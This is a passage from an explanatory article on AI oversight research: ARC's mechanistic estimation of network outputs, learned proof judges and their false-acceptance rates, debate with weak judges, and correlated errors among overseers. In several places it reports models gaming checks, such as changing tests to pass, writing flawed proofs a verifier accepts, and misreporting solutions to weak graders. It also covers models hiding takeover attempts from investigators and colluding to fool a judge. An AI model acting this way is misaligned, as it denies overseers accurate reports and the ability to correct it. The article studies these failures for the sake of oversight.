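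Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extended the method to any order K in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). At width n, a full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, or about 17 million when n is 256, but a compressed form needs only about n² numbers.

The shortcut in step 4 works because two different neurons in a random network typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so the terms it ignores shrink as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so if step 4 also handled the variances, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.341 in the example, however wide the network was. At width 256, the shortcut works for 65,280 of the 65,536 entries in the table of covariances, but using it for the other 256, which are variances, would ruin the estimate. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of such cases, the error stopped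 falling with width.

They conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the variance of a single run, is at most

c_K × (L/n)^K

where c_K depends only on the order K. Their measurements roughly fit this formula for wide or deep networks. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight and doubling the depth multiplies it by eight. Sampling's error depends only on the number of runs.

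Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The theorem holds on average over random weights and covers only polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but they expect the result to extend to it.

### How it compares with sampling

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To get the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With 2 hidden layers the advantage was about a thousandfold, but with 8 the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

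These figures count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often does worse than sampling when measured by running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

Wu and colleagues created rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a test that outputs 1 if a neuron's value is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its relative error was below 30%. Sampling with the same budget would usually produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero. About once in a hundred attempts it would produce one, giving an estimate 100 times too high. The third-order method outperformed all the alternatives until the events were nearly 100 times rarer still.

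The rare events in this test lie in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution, which cumulants describe well. The test included no planted trigger like the check for 2032.

Hilton describes experiments on small trained language models, transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The task was to estimate, with about 100,000 runs, how often a model would choose a particular word as the most likely next one, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The best methods used importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then corrects for the bias. The best method based on the model's internal values did worse than these but still beat plain sampling. However, importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the event, which may be impossible if the trigger works like a hash function.

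### Deeper networks

ARC acknowledges that its method breaks down as depth grows, and in 2026 it launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to find better ones. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed computing budget. The ratio L/n from the conjectured formula indicates how hard each set of networks is for cumulant propagation:

| Random networks | Width n | Depth L | L/n | Outcome |
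|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation beat sampling |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | The fourth-order version lost to sampling |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | The best methods were mostly variations of sampling |
| Contest, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Submissions closed on 17 October 2026 |

By this formula, the third-order method's error would be 512 times larger on the Phase 1 networks than on the four-layer ones. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

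*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's AI-assisted digest of the published entries, explains that methods did badly at depth 32 because an error in one layer's means passes to the next at almost full size, so errors accumulate over the 32 layers. The benefit of the third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, and the fourth-order method ran out of memory. Contestants also found that neurons close to the ReLU threshold tend to switch on and off together, and that this tendency grows in later layers. An estimator that treats the neurons as independent misses this. The digest doesn't cover the highest-scoring entries, because their creators published nothing.

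Correcting a single layer could make the final estimate worse. According to the digest, Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, found that errors in different layers partly cancel, so a correction in the middle of the chain disrupts this cancellation. Similarly, in the three-input circuit, one valid argument moved the estimate further from the truth.

Another contestant multiplied a second-order estimate by 0.992. This cut the squared error by about two thirds, matching the full third-order method with 1/500 of the computation. But the factor came from fitting known answers and nobody has derived it, so the correction relies on its track record.

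Mechanistic estimates also aided sampling. One contestant estimated the average activity in the sixth layer mechanistically, compared it with the average in a random sample, and used the difference to correct the sample's final result. This improved the score by a factor of 2.4 on networks that the contestant hadn't used to develop the method.

### Trained networks and real inputs

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training, but ARC doesn't yet have a method for this.

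Cumulant propagation keeps only lower-order relations between neurons, but training can make a few specific higher-order ones very important. For example, three neurons that trigger a behaviour together can be related even if every pair of them looks unrelated. The explanation would have to specify which relations the estimator should track. ARC has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained, but it doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even there.

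Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. ARC only partly understands one of them, which has 432 parameters.

The experiments used Gaussian numbers as inputs. Real inputs pose a separate problem because no formula gives the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC notes that deduction alone could not determine how often people want homework help or relationship advice. It therefore plans to learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic analysis only for the network. In a simple case, an overseer could use samples to estimate the unknown mean of a Gaussian input, then calculate the network's average output for that Gaussian.

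ARC justifies this by noting that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature that way. The argument is weaker for inputs written by people trying to make the model misbehave.

### Why ARC wants to follow training as it happens

A developer could have scrambled the finished weights, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". As a training program turns random numbers into a network, an explaining program follows each step and records structure as it appears. The explaining program may take about as long as the training itself. ARC would readily accept a doubling of the cost of training to avoid catastrophe.

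The estimator doesn't check the explanation. In ARC's example, a training program tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining program can record that this happened, but no short argument could prove it from the weights. Checking the explanation would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network, a factor of about a trillion for a trillion-parameter model. ARC doubts this would be practical.

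An overseer therefore has to run the explaining program during training or trust whoever ran it. An untrusted developer who supplied the explanation could leave out the relation that matters, like the prover who chooses which heuristic arguments to submit. The method best suits a company overseeing its own models, and a regulator who receives only the finished weights could not use it.

### Objections to the plan

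A commenter on Christiano's post asked how an explanation of a chess program would be useful if nobody could read it. Christiano replied that it should let an estimator predict how often one program beats another from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If a program sometimes played badly on purpose, its estimated chance of winning would drop in those games, even though the explanation would contain no statement that it wasn't trying. A novice could use the estimator to check an engine's 70% estimate for White without judging whether both sides had played well. Christiano expects explaining a chess program to be about as hard as explaining a language model.

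Christiano would handle attempts to seize control in a similar way, by estimating how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong if people investigated it. The estimate should jump when a model starts such an attempt. But it wouldn't jump if the model could hide the evidence from any investigation, and he accepts that this gap remains.

ARC raises the same difficulty about its catastrophe detector, the program that classifies outputs as catastrophic or safe. A model more capable than the detector could produce catastrophic outputs that the detector labels as safe. The estimator could then give a very accurate probability that the detector will flag an output, but that probability would not include the catastrophic outputs the detector misses.

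Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to help here by recognising when a good result has an unusual cause. For example, a coding model that normally passes its tests by fixing the bug might once pass them by changing the tests. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. In an overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers admits to having no idea how the method would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies how networks achieve good results.

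Another commenter objected that what makes an action acceptable may lie outside the network. Whether following an instruction literally is helpful or negligent depends on what the person wanted and on circumstances outside the model, so even a complete explanation of the computation wouldn't tell us which it is. ARC partly concedes this in its overview, which lists what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda. The objection is weaker for narrower uses, where an overseer can define an event precisely, such as a program deleting a certain file, and needs only its probability.

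Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, and he gives that less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of knowing within six to twelve months.

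## Learned judges in place of human checks

AI companies already use trained models to check other models' work, as OpenAI does with proposed code changes. A learned judge is fast and cheap to run, and it can assess claims that nobody knows how to state formally. But its verdict is also a heuristic step, so the overseer still has to accept something no person has checked.

Theorems show that a bug-free kernel never accepts a false claim, and that spot-checks and debate rarely do if their assumptions hold. No such theorem covers a learned judge, so the overseer has to test it on claims that experts have already settled, and measure the share of false claims it accepts (s) and the share of true claims it accepts (c). These figures come from past performance, so they hold only for claims like the ones in the test.

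### Judging each step or the whole proof

Proofs written in ordinary prose are a good test for learned judges because a proof assistant's kernel can't check them, but experts can usually tell whether they are valid.

One kind of judge marks each step of a proof as right or wrong, and the proof passes only if every step is marked right. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies this rule to 200 proofs that leading AI models wrote for 80 competition problems. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly flags even 2% of correct steps will reject about 55% of valid 40-step proofs, if its mistakes are independent.

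Step-by-step judging can still work well. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test on 21 research-level proofs. The step-level judge found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones, while three simpler methods repeatedly accepted invalid proofs. The step-level judge rejected one proof because an expert had assumed, without saying so, that certain numbers were positive, while the problem's definition allowed them to be zero. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that s is low, since a judge that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would catch all ten about 6% of the time.

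Other judges read the whole proof and give a single verdict, usually with a written critique. They can object when the proof leaves something out, but they often don't. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared such a grader with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and examined the 17 solutions they disagreed on. The grader was wrong about 13 of them, and in 10 cases it accepted a solution that omitted an important step.

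### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model both to write proofs and to grade them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. The verifier then learned to write a critique and predict the mathematician's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the mathematician's.

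A verifier can get this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults in it. Mathematicians therefore also scored the critiques on whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that grades critiques, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier grades highly, rather than more accurate ones.

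The next step was to train a proof writer, with the verifier as its judge. An untrained writer that had to produce a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the reward on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on how accurately the writer assessed its own work. If the self-assessment is otherwise well written, the rewards are:

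| Proof | Writer's own verdict | Verifier's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | Valid | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Valid | Fatally flawed | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Valid | Valid | 1 |

The reward encourages the writer to be honest as long as the verifier catches flaws in its proofs. When the verifier misses a flaw, the writer gets the same reward as it would for a valid proof.

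As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to find errors. Shao and colleagues had the verifier write many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on every critique that reported a fault. If enough critiques with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If no critique found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

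Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. If every critique misses a flaw, the next verifier will be trained to accept it. The quality of such labels can vary a lot. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that people who checked small batches of model-made labels from a different system agreed with 87% of one batch and only 50% of another.

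The strongest evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from experts who graded its final proofs. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, critiqued each one 64 times, and revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. The experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own attempt. These results show that the verifier was good enough to guide the search. But they aren't enough to calculate s, because Shao and colleagues don't report how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof or how many proofs the experts scored for training.

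### How often judges accept wrong proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured both error rates on 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts with PhD-level training had read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The results for five of the eleven judges were:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (c) | Invalid proofs accepted (s) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
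|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

If half of the submitted proofs are wrong, 25% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepts are wrong, as are 39% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepts. Judges also reject some flawed proofs for the wrong reason (last column). The test counts these rejections as correct, but the judge may accept another proof with the same flaw.

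GPT-5.5 was stricter than most, and 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected had only trivial faults, such as an omission that mathematicians usually allow. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning or were structurally incomplete. Only 2 of its 94 failures were structural when it wrote proofs, but as a judge it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors. So a model that rarely makes a certain kind of error may still miss it in others' proofs.

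These proofs were harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues had selected those on which a smaller model's verdicts varied. *QED* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a verifier that also used GPT-5.5. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from research projects, and mathematicians confirmed all 17. That is encouraging, but a verifier that is wrong in a tenth of its acceptances would still have about a 17% chance of getting 17 in a row right.

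Training can improve a judge considerably. Kong and colleagues trained a smaller open model on about 2,000 expert assessments and 1,200 repaired proofs, then tested it on 94 other proofs. The share of invalid proofs it accepted fell from 48% to 23%. Rewarding good critiques as well as correct verdicts contributed about five percentage points, a difference of only a few proofs. This supports the approach of Shao and colleagues, but the sample is small.

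Kong and colleagues then ran the trained judge eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if the judge accepted it every time. This reduced the error rate from 23% to 15%. If the runs had made independent mistakes, the rate would have fallen below one in 100,000. The judge accepts some invalid proofs nearly every time, so repeating the check adds much less assurance than independent checks would.

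### Giving a weak judge a critic

A second model can help the judge by pointing out an error. The theory of debate assumes that the judge answers the last question correctly. Experiments with weaker models as judges test debate when the judge may get that answer wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers more accurately. Developers could use such labels as rewards in training. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, all with answers that a program could check. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer.

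In the baseline, called consultancy, the strong model argued for its own answer and nobody replied. In the debate, a critic read the answer, decided whether to agree, and argued for that position. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that always accepts the proposed answer scores badly.

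| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
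| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

For the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The judges rejected right answers about as often as before, so s fell while c barely changed.

In the other two pairs, by contrast, the critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also stopped checking once they had the critic's opinion, and summarised it instead of testing it. The last two columns show this drop in checking for correct verdicts. Five pairs are too few to tell which difference mattered more. The size of the benefit also depended on the instructions, since a simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3.

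The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges that had benefited reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A second advocate for the answer didn't help the way a critic did. These results support asking for one independent critique, but they provide little evidence about the long debates in the theory, where each round narrows the dispute.

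### When the gap between judge and judged grows

A judge may be able to oversee a model slightly stronger than itself but not a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on this gap. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The models played four games, and in each game every model faced every other, both as the overseer and as the opponent trying to evade oversight.

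Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. From these lines they calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of links, the estimates were:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
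|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which of six players is secretly hostile | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. As the gap widens, the chance of success generally falls further, and for debate it approaches 50%.

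In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to spot than the ones weaker attackers wrote.

The figures are extrapolated from simple games that models from early 2025 played, and the opponents resisted oversight because they were instructed to. The figures are therefore better evidence for the direction of the trend than for the failure rate of any real system.

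In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the weak judge's task easier. Two strong models, the consultants, look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the discussion and decides. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which the consultants had disagreed and exactly one was right.

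| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the more accurate consultant's answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate, which did no better than a coin toss between the two answers. But an overseer who knew which consultant was usually more accurate would have done better still by ignoring the discussion and choosing that consultant's answer. When the consultants agreed, GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. It hardly checked their answers, so the result depended on whether the consultants were right. Jiang and colleagues assume the consultants are honest. Two copies of a dishonest model could agree on a false answer, and such a judge would almost always accept it.

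### What sways a model judge

Some errors of model judges are systematic. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers they had written themselves, and answers in certain positions in the order shown.

An overseer can reduce the effect of order on a judge by randomising the order, as Jiang and colleagues did with separate arguments. A judge's preference for its own work is harder to remove. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

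The bias matters most when a company uses the same model as prover and judge, which is often the cheapest arrangement. The judge may then accept a larger share of the prover's false claims than of the false claims in a general test. A judge from another developer would not be evaluating its own output, but it may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar data.

### Training a prover against the judge

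The measured rates become less informative once a developer trains the prover on the judge's verdicts, because the rate s is a share of a particular set of false claims, and training changes that set.

Suppose a judge accepts 15% of false proofs, and a developer rewards the prover for every proof the judge accepts. The prover learns to avoid false proofs that the judge rejects, but not those it accepts, which earn as much reward as valid ones. Eventually the judge may accept most of the false proofs the prover still produces. The value of s for the prover's new work could then be close to 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed and still catches 85% of the false proofs in the original test.

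The reward for DeepSeekMath-V2 creates an incentive to produce flawed proofs that the verifier accepts. On a problem that the proof writer can't solve, it receives 0.24 for reporting that its proof is fatally flawed and 1 for a flawed proof that the verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues partly counter this by retraining the verifier on the writer's new proofs, but retraining only helps with flaws that at least some critiques identify.

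False acceptances do more harm here than false rejections. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer reinforces faulty reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. A developer may therefore prefer a strict judge, even one that rejects a fifth of valid proofs, as GPT-5.5 did.

There is little direct evidence about how quickly s rises during training. Elasky and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested their protocols without training any model against the judge, and Shao and colleagues did not publish the verifier's false-acceptance rate for each round. In brief tests, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) found that a recent Anthropic model sometimes misreported its solutions and took advantage of weak graders, but described the conclusion as tentative.

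An overseer can get a more relevant figure by having experts audit the trained prover's accepted claims, as mathematicians audited all 17 proofs in *QED*. The experts' verdicts must not be used in training, or the prover will learn to satisfy the experts too.

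## How errors add up across accepted steps

Expert audits can show how often the claims a judge accepts are false. But an overseer usually relies on many accepted claims at once, so a conclusion can be far less reliable than any single step it depends on.

### Chains in which every step matters

Suppose a conclusion needs 100 heuristic steps, and each has a 1% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise this to 95%, the overseer would have to cut the error rate to about 0.05% per step. Showing that a heuristic is this reliable takes about 6,000 checks without an error. For an argument of a million steps, the error rate would have to be about one in 20 million, and showing that would take nearly 60 million checks without an error.

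A verifier that does well on single claims can do badly on long arguments. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and a tenth of the claims it sees are false. If the errors are independent, an argument that needs 100 accepted claims has a 46% chance of including at least one false claim.

An overseer who doesn't know whether the errors are independent can still use the union bound. If p₁ to pₙ are the error rates of the n steps, then

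probability that at least one step is false ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This bound holds however the errors are related, because the sum counts every case with a false step at least once. With 100 steps that each have a 0.05% chance of error, the chance of any error is at most 5%. At 1% each, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The true chance could be as low as 1%, if the steps are always all true or all false together, or as high as 100%, if exactly one is always false. An obfuscated argument with exactly one false statement is an example of this worst case.

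The union bound also lets an overseer combine steps accepted on different grounds. Suppose an argument depends on a machine-checked theorem with a 0.01% chance of not meaning what the overseer thinks, a spot-checked claim with a 1% chance of being false, and a learned judge's verdict with a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance of any error is then at most 11.01%. Most of this bound comes from the judge's verdict, so a better judge could lower it far more than extra spot-checks would.

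These sums can overstate the danger, since a conclusion may be true even if a step is false. The Kepler conjecture, for example, was true despite the errors in its original proof. But the danger can also grow with depth. The guaranteed chance of catching a lie in a debate falls to ρ^−d after d layers, and errors in mechanistic estimates of neural networks grow with the network's depth.

### Majorities and shared errors

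Redundancy can make a single step more reliable. Suppose five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. A majority vote is wrong only when at least three of them are, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that something misleads all five at once, such as an ambiguous question. The majority is then wrong 5% of the time for this reason, and 0.9% of the remaining time by chance, or about 5.8% in total. Adding a hundred more judges would remove almost all the chance errors, but the shared 5% would remain.

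Model judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten. They concluded that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same figure:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

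As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, or about 4.8, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so that answer often won the vote.

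Using more varied judges helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, which is a reason to use judges from different developers. But the errors of more accurate models also overlap more, so better judges may be less independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge and found that both made many of the same mistakes. It tested only two of the cheaper judges, and some of the overlap may come from cases where the human raters disagreed.

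Shared errors are hard to measure without knowing the right answers. Two judges who are independently wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions disagree on 18% of them, so an overseer could estimate their error rate from how often they disagree. But if they always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and this method puts their error rate at zero. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that such estimators usually assume independent errors and so fail exactly when models share errors. Contradictions provide some evidence, since a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong once, but a model can also be consistently wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, and choosing the voting method before applying it to new cases.

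### Von Neumann's reliable machines

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His basic part takes three yes-or-no signals and outputs the answer that most of them give. Suppose each incoming signal is wrong with probability at most η, and the part itself malfunctions with probability ε. By the union bound, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This is more than η, so errors can build up from layer to layer. But if the three signals should all agree and their errors are independent, the limit is

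ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With η = 1% and ε = 0.1%, this gives 0.13%, compared with 3.1% from the union bound.

If every layer votes in this way and each part's failure rate, ε, is below one sixth, the error rate settles slightly above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of just over 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, each layer loses information until the output is no better than a coin toss.

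The votes need independent signals, which take many parts to produce. Von Neumann's first design makes three copies of everything that comes before a vote, so a machine with d layers needs about 3^d parts. He called this impractical. The answer also can't be more reliable than the last part, since nothing corrects that part's mistakes.

Von Neumann avoided both problems by carrying each signal on a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, extra parts shuffle the wires and push the bundle back towards all on or all off. If each part fails 0.5% of the time, an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires, but about three times in ten billion with 10,000. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires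 to run for eight hours between errors.

These figures assume that each part fails independently of the others and of the state of the machine. Von Neumann wrote that letting failures depend on both would be much more realistic, but he used the simpler assumption. An overseer who asks 14,000 copies of one model the same question can't assume independence, because a question that misleads one copy will often mislead most of them. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether similar theorems could turn fragile arguments in ordinary language into stable ones.

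### Evidence that only looks independent

An AI can also supply many pieces of evidence for a claim, and UK AISI warns that an overseer may become overconfident if the evidence has a common source. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). All ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each of ten papers reports a reassuring result that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 3^10, or about 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they all rely on is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would produce the same results as an honest one. The ten papers then multiply the odds by only about 10, and a hundred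 more of the same kind would add almost nothing. If the odds started even, the probability of scheming is about 9%, but an overseer who treats the papers as independent would put it below 0.002%, even if every paper reported its own results correctly.

Checking pairs of papers for correlated errors may not reveal that the errors are dependent. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and paper C is wrong whenever exactly one of A and B is wrong, and right otherwise. Any two of the papers look independent, but at least two of the three are wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% if all three were independent.

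Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to AI agents that may have the same weights and training data, to the biases of human reviewers, and to the methods and assumptions of the research. The pattern of errors can also change suddenly if the next model learns to manipulate its own training, because every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. An overseer could rely on a few key papers instead of hundreds, but if an AI picks them, the overseer has to trust the AI's choice.

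Existing oversight protocols do little to solve this problem. Debate, for instance, usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, but a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related estimates. UK AISI asks whether a debate could also determine which pieces of evidence are independent.

### When people make the same mistakes

Human judges aren't independent either. UK AISI notes that their biases are highly correlated between people and over time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. Asking more people removes scattered mistakes but not the ones most people make.

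Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate that allows for mistakes in human answers even if no one knows where they are. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Before they start, Bob chooses a set of questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any other. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by their probability in an agreed distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

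The set of questions to reject would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff. The judge asks Cliff whether to reject a question, then restores the saved copy so that Cliff's earlier answers can't affect his later ones. The judge also asks Cliff about randomly chosen questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out before the debate begins which questions to reject, and Irving doesn't yet know how to let him do this gradually.

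Wei Dai suggested a case in which this rule would make it very hard for an honest Alice to win. The debate is about one computer program, and the human is replaced by an oracle that always gives the right answer about whether a program will eventually stop. Questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could rewrite every relevant answer, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. The same could happen in a debate about a single code change if ε is measured over all the questions people normally answer.

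An overseer could instead measure ε over the questions that debates reach, which are easy to record once the debaters are trained. Further training would change those questions, so the overseer would have to measure human error again. In the comments on *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, another reader asked whether any error would count as random if the model of human judgement were detailed enough. The reply was that a protocol could report uncertainty whenever errors on an ε-fraction of questions could reverse the answer. This still requires an assumption about people, but a weaker one than that their errors are unbiased.

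### Provers that keep trying

A low error rate offers little protection if the prover can try many times. Suppose a judge accepts 0.1% of false claims, and a prover submits 1,000 different false claims with independent chances of acceptance. The chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when a researcher asks a model for 1,000 proofs of a false conjecture and reads only the one that passes.

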